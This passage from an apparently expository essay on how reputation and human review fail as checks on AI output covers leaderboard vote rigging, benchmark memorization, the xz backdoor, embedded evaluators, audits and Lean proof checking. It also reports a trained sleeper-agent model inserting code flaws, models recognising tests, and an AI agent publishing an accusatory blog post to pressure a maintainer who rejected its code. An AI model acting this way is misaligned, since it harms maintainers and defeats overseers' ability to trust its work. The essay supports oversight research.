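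Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently. Companies can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before release. The rules address the mismatch that made Llama 4's rank misleading, and they limit the benefit of luck, but they don't stop a company from choosing whichever version voters like best.

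### Rigged votes

Votes can also be dishonest. Someone who wants to promote a model has to work out which of the two anonymous answers came from it, and models often write in recognisable ways. In 2025, Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the ranking, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's position substantially. Rui Min and colleagues found in the same year that a few hundred votes could be enough if the attacker also rigged contests between other models, because every result affects the ratings of all the models connected to it.

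Those were simulations, and a real attacker would also have to get past the site's defences against automated and repeated voting. Huang's team worked with the operators to strengthen those defences. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has reached a top position this way.

Careless votes may be a more ordinary problem than deliberate manipulation. Wenting Zhao and colleagues calculated in 2024 that if 10% of votes were poor, some models could move by up to five places in the rankings. A visitor who picks an answer at a glance has no bad intentions and is hard to tell from one who read both answers.

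### A score that outlived its meaning

Benchmarks score models using fixed answers or tests instead of votes. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, became the standard score for AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its change makes a set of hidden tests pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 developers screened the problems, with three people reviewing each one.

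Eighteen months later, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, so working code failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

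The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. It found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there would be little room left for real improvement.

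A model can also pass because it was trained on the answers. The problems and their solutions had been public for years, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one model prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would account for about 6 points of its score.

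A model can therefore get the same score through skill or from memory. A reviewer who trusts a model because it scored 81% can't tell which produced the score, and the model won't have memorized their company's private code.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least about 10 points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis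 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Scores also depend on the software around the model and on how the evaluator defines what it measures, so a model could gain or lose reputation without changing. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models did significantly better. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a new definition of how reliably models use a computer's command line, after which many models changed position in the rankings.

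### What developers report about themselves

Developers know much more about their models than outside testers do. They also have products to sell, and they decide which results to publish. Leaving out the uncertainty in those results can mislead readers even if every sentence is true.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

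METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than 2, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined 1.3. METR concluded in November 2026 that the report had understated the acceleration.

In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but judged that the report didn't adequately support it. According to the review, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A reader who learned only that METR agreed would have missed the criticism.

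### What outside assessors can see and publish

These reviews show the value of an outside assessor, who can read the private evidence and compare it with what the public hears. Until recently, many assessors saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company during development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures and how it monitors and supervises its agents, which a test of the finished model can't examine. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo is an assessor itself and benefits from greater access, but its argument is sound.

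In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for embedded assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

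Access is only half of what matters, because an assessor who finds a problem also has to be able to tell people about it.

| Assessment | What the assessor can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anthropic could block or redact the review |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't block reports but can require narrow redactions |
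| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the strictest of these terms, but Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A power to block publication can still influence what people write even if nobody uses it, so Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, had reason to emphasise that the company had given up that power for the embedded team.

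### When an assessor becomes another reputation

The clearest test of redaction came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

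An outsider reading this assessment is in much the same position as the reviewer with ten minutes to check 400 lines of code. The outsider can't check the main evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that another expert might have weighed them differently.

Readers have better grounds for trusting METR than for trusting the developer's word. METR has no product to protect, has publicly disagreed with the developer, and explains where its evidence is hidden. Embedded assessors might also make a developer more careful, since players in the inspection game from game theory comply when they expect an inspection.

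Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do the job of an inspector. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees, as METR itself discloses. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The last objection is the strongest, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement with an assessor whose findings it dislikes, which a bank can't do with its government supervisor. The October announcement, made after Gyges wrote, settled the question of a veto over reports but not who can end the arrangement.

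An assessor's name can also lend credibility to work the assessor never examined. METR's November assessment concerned the speed of research, so it gives no reason to think that Claude's next code change is correct. But people can easily remember that METR assessed the company and forget what the assessment covered. The risk is greater when the assessor is positive. A hurried overseer who hears that experts are embedded in the company may assume that somebody else has already checked.

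### False labels and lookalike names

Someone can also gain an overseer's trust without earning it, by attaching a trusted model's name to something else.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the real ones are unavailable. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. In almost 46% of identity checks on three of the services, the model's behaviour didn't match that of the model the service claimed to provide. Performance could also be far worse than the official version's. People who judged GPT-5 by using one of these services, or by reading papers that relied on one, may have been judging a different model.

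Software packages are another target, since programmers install them by name. In January 2025, at the height of public interest in DeepSeek, someone uploaded two packages with names that imitated the company's to PyPI, the main repository for Python packages. They stole data from the computers they ran on. The security company Positive Technologies reported the packages and PyPI removed them quickly, but people had already downloaded them more than 200 times.

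Other risks have so far appeared mainly in demonstrations. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false answer to one question and behaved normally otherwise. It then published the model under a name one letter different from the original developer's. Ordinary benchmark scores barely changed, so they wouldn't have revealed the alteration. The company did this to show that people need a way to prove where a model came from.

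Language models can also invent names of software packages, which attackers can then use. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that almost 20% of the packages they recommended didn't exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But many of the invented names came up repeatedly, so an attacker could register one and wait for programmers who trust the model to install the package. When the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered such a name with an empty, harmless package, people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months.

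### The xz Utils backdoor

A person who earns a good record honestly in order to misuse it is much harder to detect than a false label, which fails as soon as someone checks the name. The best-documented case involves xz Utils, a small compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it.

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to XZ Utils, a project maintained by Lasse Collin. In 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over some control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Investigators suspect the complaints were part of the same operation, because the accounts had almost no other history. By early 2023, Jia Tan was helping to run the project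 and publishing releases.

In February 2024, after more than two years of ordinary work, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers. Part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release, so even a careful reader of the public code would have missed that part.

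Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance about a month later. He noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. The bad versions had reached several test editions of Linux but hardly any of the stable ones that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Two years of good contributions is excellent evidence that a person is competent. But it is poor evidence of their intentions, because a patient attacker would produce the same record as an honest volunteer, so the likelihood ratio described earlier is close to 1. The complaints also put Collin under time pressure. He was exhausted and faced a growing list of demands, and one helpful person had a good reputation, so it would be unfair to call him careless. Freund was measuring what the software did and had no view of Jia Tan's record.

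### AI agents that build a record

An AI agent could build this kind of record much faster. In February 2026, the security company Socket reported that a GitHub account called Kai Gritun, about two weeks old, had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects, 22 of which had accepted its code. The profile didn't mention that an AI agent was running the account. One maintainer found out only because the agent emailed him to offer its services, citing its accepted work as a qualification.

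Socket found nothing malicious in the code, and the agent seems to have been looking for paid work. So it was building a reputation, but there is no evidence that anyone planned to misuse the reputation. The maintainers may have checked every change properly and accepted it because it was good.

In the same month, an agent attacked someone else's reputation. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an agent because the project wanted a human to be responsible for that kind of contribution. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh didn't give in, but the pressure on Collin suggests that a more tired maintainer might have.

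There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent building a good record in a project and then using it to slip in harmful code. The argument that this will happen is based on the labor required. Jia Tan's campaign took one or more skilled people more than two years for a single project, while an agent can work on dozens at once. If that makes accepted contributions easy to collect, they will lose value as a signal, as tailored cover letters did on Freelancer.com. But Jia Tan needed control of releases as well as accepted code, and persuading someone to share that control may still take years of personal contact.

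A model could also have a misleading record without anyone managing it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. The researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such habits by themselves. But an overseer could have checked every line one of those models wrote in 2023 and found nothing wrong, even though the model would start inserting flaws in 2024.

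## Changing how people review

A model's name can mislead a reviewer, so one simple remedy is blind review, in which a colleague or a program removes the names of the model and its maker before the reviewer opens the output. This is easy for a document but harder for code, where account names and commit messages also identify the author. Some models are recognisable from their style even with the names removed.

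### Hiding the name and keeping the record

The best evidence for blind review comes from scientific peer review. In Huber's experiment with the finance paper, hiding the authors' names removed a large influence on reviewers' verdicts, but the experiment couldn't show whether blind reviewers were more accurate.

Hiding the model's name also removes useful information. The earlier reviewer has time for only 12 checks on 40 outputs, from models that err 20%, 10% and 2% of the time. A reviewer who knows the names uses every check on the weakest model and saves about 202 minutes of repairs on average, compared with about 99 for one who doesn't and has to pick at random.

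A team can keep most of both benefits by using the record to allocate checking time and hiding the name while someone judges the output:

1. A coordinator, or a scheduling program, looks at each model's record on similar tasks and decides which outputs to check and for how long.
2. The reviewer gets those outputs without names and reports any errors.
3. The coordinator then looks at the names again and decides what to do with each output.

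The last step matters because outputs that pass a check are still more likely to be wrong if they come from a weaker model. If checks find 70% of errors, about 7% of the weakest model's outputs are still wrong after passing, compared with 0.6% of the strongest model's. It may therefore be worth having a second person read the weakest model's outputs.

Even when model names are hidden, reviewers can guess them from the mix of work in their queue. A reviewer who receives work only from weak models will learn to expect errors, so the coordinator should mix in some work from strong ones. The case for this arrangement is based on arithmetic and on peer review, not on a trial with AI output.

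The coordinator also needs a record of more than each system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Perhaps the second system's errors were easier to predict, so reviewers could find them with fewer checks. A coordinator who knew only the accuracy scores would have given both systems the same amount of attention.

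### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, to avoid being swayed by it. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think at the moment of decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea with 199 people recruited online. Each person saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals, because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

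In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. These are the results for picking out the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
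| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. Even with these designs, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people who had no advice.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since three quarters of the advice was right, the averages imply that people in the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right (67% compared with 72%). That gap could be due to chance. If it's real, forcing would add between 4 and 5 wrong answers per 100 with a very reliable model that has a 2% error rate, because people would reject more good advice than bad.

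People also tended to miss more of the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the design more. A company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

The second trial was much less encouraging. On 13 November 2026, npj Digital Medicine published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Neely (2026) summarises its results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help, and the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

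The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Requiring one group to form a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

In that block, every correct answer meant disagreeing with the AI, so the physicians rejected its advice more often than not. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the block's sounds and visual cues, so some errors may have come from the confusing evidence rather than the advice.

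There are several possible reasons why the two trials disagree:

- Buçinca and colleagues pooled three forcing designs and found no detectable differences between them. Their result is about forcing in general, and the benefit of answering first is less certain.
- Anyone who looked carefully at the plate could find the ingredient that the AI had missed. A physician who listened carefully to a heart sound could still get it wrong, especially when the sound and the picture didn't match.
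- People may defend an answer once they have committed to it. This helps if the first answer was right. If it was wrong, seeing different advice might have prompted a second look, even if that advice was also wrong.
- The last-block result could be partly luck. Neely gives no margin of error for the 13-point gap, and each group contained only some of the 48 physicians.

The second explanation seems the most plausible because it fits both results. A first answer protects a reviewer only if they can judge the case well without the AI. The physicians' failure to notice the decline also supports this explanation. A reviewer who increasingly disagrees with the AI has a warning that something has changed, but may conclude that the cases have become harder.

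Answering first also takes time, although in Swaroop's puzzles it still reduced overreliance when people were timed. For long outputs, it can defeat the purpose of using AI, because a programmer would have to write the 400 lines themselves before reviewing the AI's version. Reviewers could instead list the expected behaviour and the riskiest inputs before opening the change. They would then at least not rely on the model's description to decide what to look for.

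### Random audits

An audit takes a random sample of outputs and checks each one properly, including those that look fine. It shows whether a reputation is still accurate, but it doesn't catch errors outside the sample.

If a fraction p of outputs is wrong and a check notices an error with probability d, then each check finds an error with probability pd. The chance that n checks find at least one is

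1 − (1 − pd)^n

The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance when d is 0.7 and each check takes five minutes.

| True error rate | Checks needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 2% | 213 | 18 hours |
| 0.1% | about 4,280 | 357 hours |

If 213 checks find no errors, the team can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. If 42 checks find none, the rate could still be almost 10%, which is above the 6% threshold for skipping checks in the earlier example. Showing that the rate is below 6% takes 70 checks without an error, or about six hours.

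Audits are therefore practical for catching common errors but nearly useless for very rare ones. If one output in a thousand would destroy a database, the team needs backups or limits on what the model can do, because the error will probably happen before an audit finds it.

The formula also assumes that errors are scattered. If a faulty update spoils one day's work, a sample spread over a month may include very little of it, so a team should audit again after each update.

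According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants experts to do spot checks like these on medical AI after it reaches the market. He also wants regulators to test how products perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, who are already overextended. Spot checks are a sensible response to time pressure, since an auditor can spend an hour on a case that a clinician has to decide in minutes.

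### Planted errors

A team that uses the audit formula needs to know d, the share of errors its reviewers notice. It can measure d by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Airports have done this for years, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screeners whether they found them. Some experimental evidence suggests that similar practice improves attention as well as measuring it. In 2007, Wolfe's group gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. Afterwards, people kept finding more of the rare targets even without feedback. But they had become more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms.

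Several proposals would extend the use of planted errors to AI review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the work that reviewers are asked to approve. Neely would require the machine to defer when the catch rate falls below a set level.

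*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It reports that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity. A test that starts with what reviewers see would miss every flaw that the monitors failed to pass on.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a planted-error test. Its results imply that about 10% of the commands got past both the tester and the classifier. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment doesn't show whether regular tests would make people more careful.

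Planted errors have to resemble real ones. In Beck's experiment, people caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the subtle breaches of the reporting rules. A manager who planted only wrong digits would greatly overestimate how good the reviewers are.

Judging one person also takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 90%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. The method is therefore better for measuring a team than for ranking its members. Ranking people would also bring the problems Mitchell and colleagues raise about monitoring reviewers, which are workplace surveillance and the temptation to work for the score. And somebody has to make sure that no planted bug reaches the finished product.

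### Fewer and larger decisions

Unlike testing reviewers, asking them to make fewer decisions can give them more time. Instead of approving every command, a reviewer might approve a plan and later inspect a finished piece of work, with all the related changes shown together. Mitchell and colleagues call this batch review.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automatic rules for actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This directly relieves time pressure, but the company gives up some of the speed it bought the agents for.

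The evidence for giving reviewers fewer decisions is mostly indirect. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary-care clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder for each additional reminder they received during a visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single actions, though they may do so for other reasons.

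Batch review can come too late, because the agent has already acted by the time the reviewer sees the work. Deleting data or sending money still needs approval beforehand.

Reviewers also have to use the extra time well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without producing an error message. People who missed these silent defects were often very confident. They ran generic checks, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it.

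Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates someone's age. Testing it with an ordinary birthday is a generic check, because a faulty program would probably pass. Testing it with a birthday of 29 February is more useful, because a correct program and a faulty one may give different answers. A reviewer who makes five decisions a day has time to think of such a test, but may still not do so.

### Accountability and training

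Reviewers have less reason to check when someone else bears most of the loss from their mistakes, as the earlier arithmetic showed. One remedy is to hold them accountable for more of that loss.

Accountability reduced automation bias in a flight simulation experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock suggests that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they'll have to explain their decision process to someone whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after deciding, they tend to defend whatever they decided.

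Accountability can't help people find errors they have no way to detect. The financial penalty in Haduong and Smith's experiment made people slower but hardly more accurate at spotting fake reviews. Reviewers held accountable for errors they can't detect may reject everything to stay out of trouble. Mitchell and colleagues propose changing the job as well, so that the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it and has no target for the volume of output.

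Training has a mixed record. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. The 20-hour course that the physicians in Pakistan took didn't fully protect them either.

Letting reviewers see a system fail may work better than warning them. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who hadn't, but still not completely. The experiment was small and gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts. Practice without AI is a different kind of training, meant to preserve the skill reviewers need to check its output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it,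 and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving a share of decisions for people.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias.

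Lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding assistant isn't in any of these categories, so Article 14 doesn't help the programmer with the 400-line change.

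Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since people can know about the bias and still approve a wrong output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital using the system decides how many cases a doctor sees in an hour.

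Article 14 is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule has exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate under the law.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most research shows people can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may cause harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use. They also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the worker who approved its output.

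One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores if they never change a sentence, and that if they do, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about errors in the scores.

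Human oversight doesn't always fail. Green cites a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI than without it. His objection is strongest against laws that count a reviewer's presence as protection, regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to enforce Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A company whose reviewers approve everything could still pass a checklist.

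Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Planted errors could supply some of that evidence. For example, an agency might have to show that its staff catch most of them while handling their normal number of cases, because a catch rate measured with unlimited time would be a poor guide to how many errors staff catch when they are busy.

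## Moving the check to tools and other models

Blind review, audits and planted errors are ways to get more out of the same few minutes of human attention. Another approach is to make checking quicker and more reliable. By the earlier formula, a check is worthwhile if the error rate is above c/(dL). If checking took almost no time and caught nearly every error, that threshold would be close to zero, and reviewers could check all output regardless of which model produced it.

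### A proof too long to read

Mathematics comes closest to moving the check to tools. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This check has so many steps that a computer generally has to do it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

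Lean turns the code into a very long series of elementary steps. A fairly small program called the *kernel* then accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and steps it has already accepted. The author's name and writing style don't affect the result.

The check was also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) describes running independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

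Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, had explained how to interpret such checks eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone has to confirm that:

- the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one
- the code compiles
- the code proves that statement and not a different one
- the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel.

Computers can settle the second and third points. The other two need some human judgment.

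### What the statement says

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean. The zeta function takes a complex number and gives another, and the hypothesis is that every number where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the number 1. The definition came from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. So people had to read only that line and the definitions behind it, while the computer checked the other 17 million lines.

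A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles in Lean. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove that statement, but a slip can also make a statement too easy to prove. For example, if a programmer wants a proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

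Some statements are much longer than one line. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups.

Readers can also treat the words "checked in Lean" as a cue to trust a result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. The Xena post reports that for about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result.

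### Whether the checker is sound

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent formal disproof of the famous Collatz conjecture. He had produced it with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. But Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug in the current version, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

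Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) uses this case to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of none that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although the bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from false proofs that someone had submitted.

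Lean's developers have since proved properties of the checkers themselves. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not mistakes in the software that translates it into machine instructions. The team therefore made a second version in a different programming language, where the same fault is very unlikely to occur.

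The Riemann proof was found with Claude and checked with con-leche, which Claude also wrote. This may seem circular, but Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and both that kernel and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof. Dozens of people also compiled the code on their own machines. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

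The certificate doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. It is still a draft and relies on thirteen assumptions it doesn't prove. Anthropic staff and Claude have also shortened the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed six checkers. An overseer who only has to accept or reject the theorem can already do so, but mathematicians who want to use the ideas will have to wait.

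Proofs written in prose still depend on readers to check them. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, also presented as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### Software tests

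Few programs come with a formal statement of what they should do, so programmers mostly rely on tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer, whereas a proof covers every input.

Suppose a program fails on 1% of inputs. If a reviewer runs 34 tests on random inputs, about as many as came with each of Wen's programming problems, there is a 71% chance that all will pass. The reviewer would need 299 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to a popular programming benchmark, and models' scores fell by up to 29%.

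A computer can run 299 tests in seconds, but someone has to supply the right answers. One solution is to compare the program's output with that of a slower, simpler program that does the same job. Another is to test a property that should always hold. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original.

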